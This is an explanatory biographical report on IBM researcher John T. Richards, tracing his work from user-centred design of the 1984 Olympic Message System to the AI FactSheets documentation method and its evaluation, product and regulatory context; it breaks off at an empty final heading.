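# John T. Richards: from human-computer interaction to AI FactSheets at IBM Research

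## Who is John T. Richards, and what did he do at IBM before AI?

John T. Richards is a cognitive psychologist who joined IBM Research in 1978. For four decades he designed interactive computer systems and studied the people who used them. Around 2018 he turned to trust in artificial intelligence, and he is one of the researchers behind IBM's AI FactSheets. A FactSheet is a collection of facts about one AI model or service, drawn from its whole life cycle, that a customer, model validator or regulator can consult before relying on the model or service.

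Richards earned a BA in psychology from Alma College in 1974, then an MS (1976) and a PhD (1978) in cognitive psychology from the University of Oregon. He joined IBM the same year he finished his doctorate. According to SIGCHI (2021), the computer-human interaction group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), he joined a team that was creating "the world's first voice mail system". That claim comes from an award text, which is weak evidence that the system was first. SIGCHI does not name the system, but it was probably the line of prototypes behind IBM's Audio Distribution System (ADS), since Richards and four colleagues later wrote that they had done much of the design and programming for those prototypes.

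The voice mail work included what SIGCHI describes as one of the earliest user interface management systems. Such a system keeps prompts, menus and the order of steps separate from the program's functions, so a designer can reword a prompt or drop a step without changing the rest of the program. The Human Factors Society gave the work its Alexander C. Williams Jr. Award, which honours contributions to the design of a major operational system. Separating interface from function was also important in the team's next project.

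### The Olympic Message System

IBM provided a voice mail system for the 1984 Olympic Games in Los Angeles, which drew about 10,000 athletes and officials. The athletes lived in dormitories on two university campuses, and many of their families, friends and personal coaches had stayed at home. *The 1984 Olympic Message System* (1987), by John Gould, Stephen Boies, Stephen Levy, Richards and Jim Schoonard, describes the system's design from start to finish. The five had set out both to build a working system and to test a design method, so they kept a diary, saved early versions of their materials and built usage recording into the final product.

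The method was user-centred design, which means designing a system by studying its intended users, testing versions with them and revising after each test. The team put it as three principles:

1. *Early focus on users and tasks.* Designers first find out who the users will be and what work they will do, partly by studying them directly and partly by bringing some of them into the design.
2. *Empirical measurement.* Intended users react to printed scenarios and manuals early on, and later do real work on simulations and prototypes, while the designers observe and record.
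3. *Iterative design.* Tests will turn up problems, and the designers fix them and test again, as often as necessary.

Many designers told the team that all this was obvious. The team replied that, of 450 system designers and developers who wrote down the steps they would recommend for designing an office system, 26 percent mentioned none of the three principles and another 35 percent mentioned only one.

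An athlete could use the system from almost any push-button telephone. She dialled in, entered a three-letter country code, her last name and a password, and heard her new messages in the senders' own voices. A parent in Ireland, who might have only a dial telephone, called the Irish Olympic committee's office in Los Angeles. A staff member there found the athlete's name, connected the call and got off the line, and the parent left a spoken message and hung up.

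The team began work in December 1983 by printing scenarios of whole calls, with every prompt and key press in order, before anyone wrote code. Such scripts reveal conflicts that a list of functions, the more usual starting point, would hide. People who read the scenarios could also object while changes were still easy to make. Based on their comments, the team dropped three planned functions before programming them: a notice to the sender that the recipient had heard a message, messages to a distribution list, and outgoing calls to athletes who had mail waiting.

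The team wrote the user guides next, also before coding. It went through more than 200 versions of the English guide for athletes and more than 50 of the one for family and friends. Some of the revisions also affected the system's design. While writing the guides, for instance, the team realized that a national committee might register a French-speaking Canadian for English prompts, so operators would need a way to switch an individual athlete's language. The team also used its test results when powerful people proposed poor rewrites of the guide, which happened more than once. It invited each of them to try the new text on about 25 users and compare the results with the existing ones.

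Simulations started within a few weeks. The team ran the system on a mainframe whose terminals had function keys in the same three-by-four layout as a telephone. A participant pressed keys and spoke a message, while the experimenter typed the message in and read the system's prompts aloud. The simulation used the real program, which the team could move unchanged, in minutes, to the smaller IBM Series/1 computers that would produce actual sound. The team's interface-building software, the Voice Toolkit, made this possible by holding the whole interface in tables that were easy to edit. Richards's own contribution to the project is clearest in the toolkit, because he was first author of the separate report on it, with Boies and Gould.

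The team learned things from the simulations that it could not learn from the scripts. Four spoken options in one prompt were too many, so the team removed "hang up" from the menu. When participants got stuck, the experimenters asked them what they wished they knew at that moment, and the answers became the help messages. An American who entered a wrong but valid country code might suddenly hear instructions in Russian. The team made the star key undo the last action, but noted that this gave users one more thing to learn.

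From February 1984 the team demonstrated a version with sound, mostly to people from outside the United States who knew little about computers. They were advised to remove functions, and they cut two that already worked. Families could no longer review a message before sending it, and athletes could no longer insert words into the middle of one. The system talked users through every step, so each extra function meant extra prompts for everyone, including people who would never want it.

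The team also gathered evidence less formally. A former Olympian from Ghana advised them on how athletes spend their days. They visited the two campuses against the advice of people who thought maps would be enough, and came back convinced that classroom training would be impractical. They decided on kiosks instead, and put an eight-foot hollow cylinder in the front hallway of IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, with drawings of screens and a telephone pasted on it. Passers-by commented, and the team moved the drawings around for a month. They also held contests with prizes, including one for whoever sent John Richards his fifth new message, and asked computer science students to try to crash the system.

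By April the team thought the interface was excellent. Then they installed it at a pre-Olympic event with competitors from 65 countries, and in five days collected 57 usability problems. Delegations from Oman, Colombia, Pakistan, Japan and Korea could not use it because of the language barrier. European users confused the Olympic country code with an international dialling prefix. The greeting played in English and then in French, and new users waited for silence before they dared press a key. Some users from the Middle East and the Far East did not know which of their names to enter. Until then, the team had tested the sign-on sequence only on English speakers.

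The repairs show why the team later added a fourth principle, that one group should be responsible for every aspect of usability. To fix the dialling-prefix confusion, the team added three words to a prompt, "three-letter Olympic". They then had to add those words to the help messages, the printed guides and all the translations. In a project with a separate department for each of these, the departments would have to negotiate even a change this small.

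The finished system worked in 12 languages and ran on a network of more than 35 computers around Los Angeles. A small group had developed it in eight months by building on the existing ADS code. It ran day and night for the four weeks the villages were open and never went down entirely. Gould and colleagues counted 4,601 Olympians who used it, about 40 percent of those present, and 18,642 messages sent to them. Nearly two thirds of the messages (11,778) came from people outside the Games, mostly the parents, friends and coaches the system was for. Fellow Olympians sent another 5,713, and athletes left the remaining 1,151 for themselves. The team reported one to two uses a minute around the clock, and their total of 43,185 uses over four weeks averages just over one a minute.

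### What one system can prove

Richards and his co-authors acknowledged the limits of their evidence, which came from one system and one method. They called their data correlational. They wrote that showing their principles worked better than another method would require building the same thing several ways with everything else held constant, which is practical only for much smaller problems.

They also credited the success to Boies's forceful leadership and to the skills and facilities of a large laboratory. The Olympics made it easier to get what they wanted, and the fixed start and end dates let them work at the pace they did. Most of them had worked on the prototypes of ADS. A team like that might have done well with a different method. Another weakness, which they mention only in passing, is that they set no numerical usability targets at the outset, although they advise others to. The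 judgment that the system succeeded therefore rests on the usage counts, the reliability record and the designers' own impression, from working in the villages every day, that the athletes liked it. Usage is an awkward measure because athletes far from home had strong reasons to use any channel that worked, and about 60 percent of them never used this one.

The team followed these principles on a large project with an extremely firm deadline. Designers often told them that nobody could do this, and a single case is enough to refute that claim.

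The April field test is better evidence for the method than the project's overall success. The team had tested the interface repeatedly and believed it was finished, but the field test found 57 problems, most of which they could trace to a cause. This supports iteration fairly directly. It does not show that only this method would have found the problems, since a few early sessions with Arabic or Korean speakers might have caught several of them sooner.

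### From the User Interface Institute to programmer productivity

After the voice mail work, Richards helped form IBM's User Interface Institute and later led it. SIGCHI credits the group with research in usability engineering and in object-oriented programming, a style in which programmers build software from self-contained units that combine data with the operations on it. *The Experience of Learning and Using Smalltalk*, a 1989 article in *IEEE Software*, combined the two subjects by studying programmers as users of Smalltalk, an early object-oriented language. A conference paper on the institute's research followed in 1991.

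Richards then returned to design and development, according to SIGCHI. The bibliography page *John T. Richards* fits that account, since it lists no papers by him between 1991 and 1998, though it gives its count as a minimum.

SIGCHI attributes three systems of this later period to Richards and his team, including NetVista and SmartPad. NetVista gave K-12 schools safe access to the internet through self-managing servers, which suited schools without a technician. The team described it in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1998. SmartPad, which SIGCHI calls "IBM's first mobile e-business application", let people shop from a handheld device. A 2001 paper on designing a grocery application for a palm computer belongs to the same line of work. SIGCHI gives no user numbers or test results for either system, so the evidence is much thinner than for the Olympic Message System.

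The third system, accessibilityWorks, was an award-winning browser extension for people with visual, motor and cognitive disabilities; it received several awards. Because an extension can change how a page looks or responds after it reaches the user's browser, it can help even on sites whose owners haven't considered accessibility. Papers from 2005 and 2007 describe the work on an open-source browser, which was Firefox in the 2007 paper.

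The extension was part of Richards's years of accessibility research, much of it with Vicki Hanson. This work began with older users, including papers on web accessibility for seniors in 2001 and on adapting the web for them in 2003. The research later shifted from building tools to examining the web itself, with *Web accessibility as a side effect* in 2012 and Hanson and Richards's *Progress on Website Accessibility?* in 2013.

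At the same time, he worked on the productivity of programmers who wrote scientific software and parallel software, which splits one computation across many processors. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work through its High Productivity Computing Systems initiative. SIGCHI describes the approach as combining empirical study with behavioural modelling. One of the tools was CogTool, which predicts how long a practised user needs for a task by adding up the times for steps such as pressing keys, pointing and thinking. Richards's publication list includes a 2010 paper on modelling programming tasks with CogTool and a 2014 article in *Communications of the ACM* on a decade of progress in parallel programming productivity.

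The modelling was also applied to accessibility. A prediction based on the step times of a typical sighted adult will be wrong for someone who listens to a page through a screen reader, or for a 75-year-old. A 2010 paper used keystroke-level models of skilled screen reading, and a 2012 paper used age-specific models.

### Honours and present post

Richards received ACM SIGPLAN's *Distinguished Service Award* in 1996, the earliest year on the list of recipients. ACM made him a Fellow in 1998 for contributions to user-centred software design and service to the programming languages community, according to *John T. Richards*. SIGCHI confirms the fellowship but does not give a year.

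In human-computer interaction, he received SIGCHI's Lifetime Practice Award in 2021. He is also a Fellow of the British Computer Society and a member of IBM's Academy of Technology, and holds nine Outstanding-level awards from IBM. By 2021, he had been an honorary professor in the engineering school at the University of Dundee in Scotland for several years.

In 2021 he was a Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM. His recent work includes *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) and a paper that IBM Research lists at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Several researchers share his name, so the safest way to find his papers is to search by his ORCID, a permanent author identifier (0000-0001-8489-2170).

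## What are AI FactSheets, and what did Richards add to them?

Two articles in the July/September 2019 issue of the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* document Richards's move into AI. One, with 18 authors, describes AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit for detecting and reducing bias in AI models. The other, *FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and 12 others, proposes the form of AI documentation that Richards worked on for the next several years. The biography printed with it describes him as now working to promote trust in AI.

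IBM researchers posted a first version of the FactSheets paper in August 2018, without Richards as an author. He joined the author list during the following year. He may have begun working on the project before then, since people often contribute before they become authors. The author lists do not show what he contributed, and his position in the journal's list does not indicate it because the order is alphabetical.

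### The original proposal

Arnold and colleagues borrowed their idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier's own written assurance, with evidence, that a product meets stated requirements. Such declarations are common in telecommunications and transport. They are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests itself. Certification is stricter. For instance, US rules require that a laboratory accepted by the consumer safety regulator test children's products.

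The proposed FactSheet had five groups of questions:

- *Purpose:* what the AI service does, who should use it, and what customers have used it for so far.
- *Basic performance:* which datasets and measures the supplier tested it with, what the results were, and whether an outsider could check them.
- *Safety:* whether the supplier looked for bias, whether anyone can explain the outputs, and what happens when new data differ from the training data.
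- *Security:* how someone could attack or abuse the service, and how the supplier protects users' data.
- *Lineage:* which data and settings went into each version, so that an auditor can later establish exactly what was running on a given date.

Suppliers could add new test results to a FactSheet but never remove old ones, and any change to the service would require a new version.

The article focuses on AI services, which customers call over a network, more than on single models, for three reasons. First, developers who build on AI usually deal only with the service, which may have many models and datasets behind it. A speech translation service, for example, might combine speech recognition, text translation and speech synthesis. Second, the data scientists who build a service often have expertise that the software developers who buy it lack. Third, the service has to be tested as a whole,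 because safe parts can form an unsafe system and careful design can make a safe system from unsafe parts.

Two related proposals cover those parts. Datasheets for datasets, from Timnit Gebru and colleagues, record where a dataset came from, what it contains, its possible biases and its suggested uses. Model cards, from Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, report how one trained model performs under various conditions and the context its makers intend it for.

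Arnold and colleagues raised the obvious objection to a supplier's declaration, that suppliers will test their products under flattering conditions. They wanted standards to specify the measures and test conditions precisely enough for customers to repeat the tests, which they hoped would make outside testing unnecessary in most cases. But they reported that no such standards existed yet, and they accepted "Proprietary" as a valid answer to some questions, so an early FactSheet was only about as trustworthy as the company that wrote it. Arnold and colleagues expected competition to push suppliers towards openness, and thought third-party certification might follow for the applications with the highest stakes.

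### What happened when developers tried to fill one in

*Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde et al., 2019) investigated whether people could answer the questions on the list. Richards was one of its seven authors.

They first interviewed six data scientists, half from outside IBM's research and development organisation, about what they might use a FactSheet for. One had inherited a model that did badly on new data and wanted to know how its makers had built it. Another wrote long reports to justify choosing one model over others, and a third had to explain a model's performance to a manager with no background in statistics. Five of the six thought FactSheets would be valuable. The exception was the most senior, who already had settled ways of working.

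Next, the team recruited nine developers of AI models or services from elsewhere in IBM. Each received a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers, then wrote one for their own model. The team asked them to imagine that it would appear in a marketplace where users compare and choose models. Six returned for a second round with only ten questions, which they answered in one-hour sessions with one of the researchers. Afterwards, the researcher asked them why they had included each piece of information. The developers liked the shorter form but still found the task difficult and slow.

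Part of the trouble was that people forgot what they had done. In one case, a data scientist had reduced a small table of training data, 1,000 rows by 25 columns, to 12 columns. Although the data scientist was still available to ask, it took several hours over two days to work out what had happened to the data, and the answer came only when the file of code that had made the changes was found.

The team's remedy was to record facts as they arise, automatically where possible, and otherwise by letting people type a short note in whatever tool they are using. IBM filed a patent application on this idea on 1 November 2019, and the patent office granted it in March 2022 as US patent 11,263,188. *Generation and management of an artificial intelligence (AI) model documentation*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, lists 15 inventors, including Richards. In the patented method, a computer reads a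 policy that specifies which facts to collect about a model. It then reads those facts and a template that determines which of them to include and in what order, and stores the result as a FactSheet. In another claim, the system assembles a FactSheet for an application containing several models from the FactSheets of those models.

Automation does little for the other problems the study found. Most developers assumed that bias was not an issue for their model and declared the question not applicable, even when the researchers' further questions showed that it might be. Hind and colleagues attributed this to unfamiliarity with how bias can arise. For example, a developer may check that the training data contain no column for race but not look for other columns that correlate with it. A tool could compute a bias measure, but someone must first realize that the measure is relevant.

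Developers also did not know whom they were writing for. Those who knew a model well left out information a newcomer would need. The team found two exceptions, in fields where the readers are known in advance. In human resources, a fixed group from particular business units and regions reviewed the pay and retention models each year. In financial services, separate teams wrote around 100 pages of documentation for regulators whose criteria they knew.

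The samples were small, and all nine developers worked for IBM, which had invented FactSheets, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that anyone else would want them. The difficulties they had with the forms are more convincing, because IBM had reason to hope that its own staff would find them easy. The study did not test whether a finished FactSheet helped anyone make a better decision.

### The seven-step method

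Richards's clearest contribution responds to these difficulties. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) described how to decide what a FactSheet should contain, based on their experience making them for nearly two dozen models, in areas ranging from language translation to weather forecasting and crop yields. Their main conclusion was that no single form would suit everyone, so an organisation needs several FactSheet templates, each a set of questions for a particular audience. Most of the work is in choosing the questions.

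The paper follows two invented employees. Priya, a data scientist, builds a model, which makes her a fact producer. Carmen, a model validator, tests the model independently before the company uses it, and she is the fact consumer. A FactSheet team runs the process.

1. *Know the consumers.* The team asks Carmen what she does now, what decisions the FactSheet should help her make, and how much she knows about data science and about the problem the model addresses.
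2. *Know the producers.* The team asks Priya what she did that nobody else knows about, and whether she has ever talked to Carmen about what Carmen needs. It helps to ask about a recent or especially difficult model, not about models in general.
3. *Create a template.* The team chooses the questions, groups them under headings and words them so that Priya will give short, relevant answers. It also decides whether a person or a tool will supply each answer.
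4. *Fill it in.* The team tries out the template itself, looking for terms that Carmen won't understand and details that she will miss.
5. *Have real producers fill it in.* Priya answers the questions about building the model, and other people answer those about its purpose, validation and deployment. Whole sections may grow, shrink or disappear at this stage.
6. *Evaluate it with consumers.* Carmen goes through the FactSheet item by item, imagining that she is using it for her job. She identifies what is missing, superfluous or confusing, and ranks the information by importance, including whatever was missing. The team asks separately about how the FactSheet presents it.
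7. *Make templates for other audiences.* The team repeats the process for regulators, review boards, sales staff or customers.

This sounds laborious, and Richards and colleagues concede that one person could write a template faster. They advise starting with one person in each role, talking to each for half an hour, and revising quickly without trying to perfect any version. They argue that skipping the steps wastes more effort than it saves, because it leads to poor documentation, repeated requests for missing information and tests based on wrong assumptions. That is plausible, but the paper gives no figures to support it and doesn't compare the method with a simpler one.

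The procedure addresses the previous year's problems fairly directly. Priya now knows her reader, and the team asks her about risk and potential harm before she sees a form where she could write "not applicable". It helps less with forgetting, because a conversation held after the model is finished comes too late to capture what Priya did months earlier.

### One model, two audiences

The paper's worked example is an object detector, a model that draws boxes around things in a photograph and labels them. IBM offered it in the Model Asset eXchange, an open-source catalogue of models that developers could use in their own software. The template for the catalogue had ten questions, chosen for developers deciding whether to adopt a model. They covered topics such as the tasks the model was meant for, when it performed badly, and what sort of data it would need for retraining. They also covered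 the model's inputs and outputs, so that a developer could judge how hard it would be to connect to the rest of a program.

The completed FactSheet openly describes the detector's weaknesses. The detector recognizes 80 kinds of object and scores 21 out of 100 for accuracy. Even the mildest level of random noise or blur cut the stability of its output to about half. It may label a truck as a car, with low confidence, or miss it. The detector does not explain its predictions, and nobody had tested how a shift to a different kind of image would affect it. The FactSheet cites a study of gender bias in image captions that used the same training data, and warns that nobody had fully evaluated other kinds of bias.

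Richards and colleagues then imagine that a developer builds the detector into a service for a city. Residents photograph damage such as graffiti, broken glass or open hydrants, and the service identifies the problem and uses the phone's location to send a repair crew. The city's AI ethics review board must decide whether to allow the service.

The board needs a different template. It has little use for architectural details, since the general class of model is enough to place the service on a risk scale. But it needs to know how the service handles personal data, because someone could probably trace a photo to the phone's owner. Within the European Union, it also needs to know whether the service complies with data protection law. It wants to know what is in the training and test data, because residents take photos at odd angles and in bad light, and standard test images may not include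 enough of these.

The question about bias changes most. Crowded streets may make damage harder for the model to detect, so less crowded and more affluent neighbourhoods could get more repairs. The board's template therefore includes a question about all possible fairness issues, even if the training data contain no protected attributes such as race or sex. The catalogue FactSheet would not have alerted the board to this problem, because its bias section is about gender in captions and nobody writing it could have foreseen a repair service. The problem comes from how the city uses the model, which is a good reason to document services as well as models.

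The example is limited evidence. The city service is hypothetical, and the paper gives only part of the board's template, which nobody filled in. The catalogue template is real, but its ten questions are almost identical to the ten that Hind and colleagues had used in 2019. They had selected those questions because the same ones recurred in the first round of FactSheets. So the catalogue template seems to be based largely on what producers wrote, although the method puts consumers first.

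### The 2021 version

The following year, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues published a revised account, *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, which keeps the seven steps but leaves out the object detector. They also suggest involving the communities that a model affects, such as loan applicants or patients, as well as producers and consumers. In the city example, that would mean asking people who live on the crowded streets.

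They also report strongly positive early feedback from three teams at IBM. The data scientists said that having a particular reader in mind gave them a sense of purpose and made it easier to decide which facts to include. They took up to 24 working hours to complete a FactSheet, and spent about half of that time collecting feedback from consumers and revising. Richards and colleagues think better tools could reduce this time, but people in different jobs would still have to meet and talk. The praise is weak evidence because it came from colleagues at the same company. A later field study in healthcare examined FactSheets more closely.

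### How the method compares with the Olympic one

The seven steps resemble the methods Richards used on the Olympic Message System, though this comparison is the report's own. The 2020 paper says that user-centred design motivated the method and cites a Wikipedia entry, which the 2021 version replaces with a 2005 article on design practice. Neither version cites the 1987 Olympic study.

| Olympic principle | Closest part of the FactSheet method |
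|---|---|
| Early focus on users and tasks | Interviews with consumers and producers before anyone writes a template (steps 1 and 2) |
| Empirical measurement | Trial runs by the team, then by real producers and consumers (steps 4 to 6) |
| Iterative design | Revision throughout, then new templates for new audiences (steps 5 to 7) |
| One group responsible for all of usability | The FactSheet team |

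The two methods differ most in measurement. The Olympic team watched people use prototypes, whereas Carmen only imagines doing her job with the FactSheet and then gives her opinion. People are often poor judges of what they would need. A stricter version of step 6 would give Carmen a flawed model and its FactSheet and test whether she catches the flaw.

The resemblance doesn't prove that Richards carried the method over from 1984, because user-centred design was standard practice by 2020 and at least two of his co-authors, David Piorkowski and Stephanie Houde, had backgrounds in it or in related fields. But his decades of designing this way probably made some difference.

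### Who did what

None of the FactSheets papers lists individual contributions, so the best clues are author order and job descriptions. Richards is listed first on both versions of the method, and neither list is alphabetical, which suggests that he led that part of the work. The FactSheet concept came from a larger group.

Michael Hind was first author of the 2019 study with developers and co-authored the other papers. He is a Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM Research and works on AI governance and transparency. His IBM profile page, *Michael Hind*, credits him and his colleagues with launching AI FactSheets as a commercial offering and says he works with customers to get research into products.

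Piorkowski, the second author on both versions of the method, joined IBM Research in 2016 and studied how AI developers work. Houde, the second author of the 2019 study, had been a lead user experience designer at IBM Research since 2018 and had earlier designed software at Apple. Aleksandra Mojsilović, a co-author throughout, headed IBM's Foundations of Trustworthy AI department in 2019.

Kush Varshney led the machine learning group in that department. The 2020 paper acknowledges his guidance and comments on the draft, and he became an author of the 2021 version. He is now an IBM Fellow and leads IBM Research's strategy on human-centred trustworthy AI, according to IBM's *Kush R Varshney, PhD*.

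## Did the FactSheet method work for the teams that tried it?

Most of the people who tried the method liked it, and nearly all preferred the documents it produced to what they had before. Almost all the evidence comes from *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022), carried out inside IBM by three of the people who wrote the method. The study followed a healthcare AI organisation that applied the method's seven steps to four models over three months. None of the organisation's staff had training in human-centred design.

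The models had little in common beyond healthcare. One set helped investigators of fraud and waste in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, find the relevant parts of insurance policies. Another model, already in its 21st version, predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay. A third, still in development, predicted surgical complications, and the last identified groups of people whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances improved.

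The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people. Seven interviews lasted about an hour each and were with members of the FactSheet teams, one of whom spoke about two models. The other ten lasted about half an hour each and were with consumers, including a product manager, a regulatory specialist and a database administrator. Only the fraud and mortality FactSheets were finished in time for consumers to judge them.

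### What the teams and their readers reported

| Did the process help the team to... | "Yes" answers out of seven |
|---|---|
| make documentation more consistent? | 7 |
| evaluate whether documentation was useful? | 6 |
| identify new documentation needs? | 5 |
| create useful documentation? | 4 |
| improve its documentation practices? | 3 |
| identify new consumers? | 2 |

Everyone expected better consistency, mainly because facts scattered across many documents would now be in one place. Newly discovered needs included fields for a model's maturity and for the data and technology it requires to run. Two people discovered new FactSheet consumers, and both worked on the fraud models, which came first. Later teams started from the fraud template, so they may have had less to discover.

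A data scientist on the fraud models tried to save time by skipping step 1, in which the team finds out what consumers need. The plan was to fill in a FactSheet based on an example from IBM's website and then ask consumers for comments. The team soon realized that "a lot of this stuff isn't right" and rewrote much of it. After that, the other teams talked to consumers first. Three of the six team members called step 1 the most important of the seven.

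The teams also adapted the method. They showed a consumer the relevant parts of a FactSheet as soon as those parts were ready. IBM's instructions did not say how long the process should take, so a software architect drew up a six-week schedule.

The ten consumers rated the finished FactSheets highly on seven qualities, such as completeness and vocabulary, and nine found them better than earlier documentation. The tenth already knew the mortality model's existing documents well and saw no benefit. Several expected to need fewer meetings to understand a model, and a consultant had copied an approved description straight into a document for a client.

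Even so, seven of the ten said something was missing. The product manager wanted prices and a list of existing customers, and a data scientist wanted the history of the model's evaluations. A business analyst could not tell from the performance scores whether the model was good: "What's a good range? What's a bad range?" The regulatory specialist found no adequate account of known risks or of what the team had done to reduce them. That gap is the most worrying, because a large part of a FactSheet's purpose is to help people judge risk.

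Piorkowski and colleagues offer several explanations. The teams averaged only two rounds of revision with consumers, and may have left some things out to keep the document short. The interviewers also asked about each quality separately, which may have led people to notice gaps they had missed before. If so, FactSheet teams should ask equally specific questions in step 6.

### What it cost

Team members reported spending between 6 and 24 hours each on the template and FactSheet. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, a summary by Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives this range as the work needed for a single FactSheet. That understates the work, because the range is per person. Two people spent a total of 39 hours on the fraud FactSheet, and three people spent a total of 33 hours on the one for the mortality model. Neither total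 includes the consumers' time.

That is still a modest effort for documenting a medical model that may be in use for years. The teams most often complained about finding time to meet consumers. Some also struggled to locate old documents or had to draft answers on subjects they knew little about.

Piorkowski and colleagues conclude that an organisation can reuse a template with very little additional work. The drafting times only partly support this. The draft for the social-circumstances model took six to eight hours, but the draft for the surgery model took 24, even though its author had already worked on the mortality FactSheet.

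### How strong the evidence is

The paper first appeared in January 2022 as a "case study". The authors revised and retitled it in March 2024, but the results did not change. They added the cautions that the participants worked for the same company as the researchers, though in a different organisation within it, and were describing their experiences from memory. In 2022 the authors expected the shortage of tools for gathering facts to ease rapidly, but in 2024 they wrote only that better tools could help.

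All three evaluators had also co-written the 2021 paper by Richards and colleagues that set out the method. They conducted and interpreted the interviews themselves, and participants may have been reluctant to criticize colleagues' work in person. The "no" answers in the table suggest that participants were not merely being polite. The study may also overlap with the favourable feedback from three IBM teams in the 2021 paper, which gives the same maximum of 24 hours, so counting the two as separate confirmations would be unwise.

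The lack of a comparison group matters more. The benefit people praised most was having everything in one place, and a fixed form would have provided that too. The study is decent evidence that one organized document beats many scattered ones, but weaker evidence that tailoring the document helped. The best support for tailoring is a single anecdote, the story of the skipped step. A fairer test would give some teams a fixed form and others the seven steps, then compare the results.

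The only outcome the researchers measured was the participants' opinions. They did not test whether a FactSheet helped anyone catch a flaw, reject an unsuitable model or avoid harming a patient. They also looked only at documents for internal use. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, point out that what an organisation publishes about an AI system may leave out important details that its internal documents contain.

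### From research method to IBM product

In December 2020, more than a year before the evaluation study appeared, IBM (2020) announced plans to build AI FactSheets into Watson Studio, its software for developing models, over the following year. On IBM's blog, Dobrin (2020) described software much like the system in IBM's pending patent application, with reports for different readers. He cited a survey, commissioned by IBM, in which 68 percent of AI professionals at larger companies said their teams spent a medium or large amount of time on documentation. His example customer was an imaginary telecommunications company. The announcement named real customers, including EY and Regions Bank, but they were using other Watson functions.

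The product still exists in 2026, but according to IBM's *AI Factsheets*, customers must now use it within watsonx.governance, a larger set of tools for managing AI models and their risks. IBM's product page, *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance*, describes factsheets as "nutritional labels" that record facts about a model automatically. The tools also work with models on other companies' platforms, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, and customers can download a factsheet for an audit.

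Automatic recording deals with the forgetting that slowed IBM's developers in 2019. But according to IBM's documentation in February 2025, each new evaluation in a factsheet overwrites the last. This matters to auditors, and it departs from the 2019 proposal, which would have forbidden suppliers to remove old test results. The data scientist in the healthcare study also wanted this history. A customer can export a report and archive it, but someone has to remember to do so before the next evaluation.

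The software mostly records technical details, such as the model's name, provider, settings and scores. Someone still has to find out what a validator or regulator needs to know, which was the step the healthcare teams valued most. IBM's announcements and documentation show that the product is on sale, but not that it works. They include no figures for how many customers complete factsheets or consult them before making a decision.

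### Why documentation tools go unused

Other documentation tools have struggled to win users, and a recent review offers some reasons. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, examined 59 publications on documenting datasets, 51 of which proposed tools. One of the four authors works at IBM Research. They identified four habits among toolmakers that may hold back adoption:

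- They disagree about how documentation is supposed to help, and rarely show that it does.
- They design general tools without much knowledge of the people who will use them. For 30 of the 51 tools, the publications did not mention involving users or other stakeholders in the design.
- They overlook much of the work they create, such as tracking down how a company paid the people who labelled its data.
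- They leave it to someone else, at some later date, to fit the tool into an organisation's routines.

In their review, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues single out the healthcare study as one of the few that involved the relevant people. But they object that because FactSheets vary by industry and model, users are left to do the tailoring. They also note that the inventors of FactSheets borrowed the idea of a supplier's declaration without explaining how people who use such declarations had contributed to the new version.

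The complaint about tailoring is fair, though Richards's method is an attempt to explain how to do it, and the 39 hours spent on the fraud FactSheet give an idea of how much work it takes. The review is limited as an explanation of adoption because it covers what toolmakers wrote and includes no interviews with people who had tried a tool and given up, or had never tried one.

Research into dataset documentation on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models, found that the most popular datasets generally have completed documentation, but the vast majority of all datasets do not. Where documentation exists, the sections on social and ethical questions are often brief or empty. Developers at IBM had similarly declared bias "not applicable" in 2019.

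The difficulty also arises outside IBM. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, a 2022 paper by Amy Heger and colleagues, reports interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company. They wanted documentation that adapted to their circumstances, fitted into their existing tools and was automated wherever possible. They also failed to see how the questions they were given related to responsible AI.

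Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend that researchers pause the design of new tools and work on making institutions, rather than individuals, responsible for documentation. For the healthcare teams, that might have meant setting aside time to meet with consumers and keeping records that people could find.

### Can one form serve everyone?

A law can also make documentation an institution's responsibility, but regulators usually want a standard form. Richards and his colleagues hold that no single template can serve every reader. The European Union now offers a test of that claim. Its AI Act requires documentation from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which other companies can build into many different products. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps providers comply and includes a standard form. The European Commission lists IBM among the signatories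 in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* uses one fixed set of items for three groups of readers. These are national authorities, companies that build on a model ("downstream providers"), and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU. The form marks which readers each item is for, and some items come in more than one level of detail.

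| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Included | Included | Not included |
| Intended uses | Included | Included | Included |
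| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Not included | Not included | Included |

Downstream providers should receive their items without asking, while the authorities must request theirs and give a legal basis and a purpose.

So a single form can serve several kinds of reader if someone has worked out in advance what each needs. This is only partly at odds with the work of Richards and his colleagues. In their 2022 summary, Piorkowski and colleagues suggested a nearly universal top level with more specialized information beneath it, and the healthcare teams reused one template for four very different models. A fixed form also lets the AI Office compare the same item across companies, which would be much harder if each company had designed its own template.

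The form works less well when its readers or the uses are harder to predict. It has no column for the public or for people affected by a model's decisions. Suppose the city in Richards's example built its repair service on a general-purpose model. From the form, the city would learn the model's intended uses and, in general terms, how the provider had processed the data, but not what the provider had done to detect bias. The ethics board would also need its own questions, because the form would not prompt it to ask about crowded neighbourhoods.

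## What has Richards argued about trust and risk in AI since 2021?

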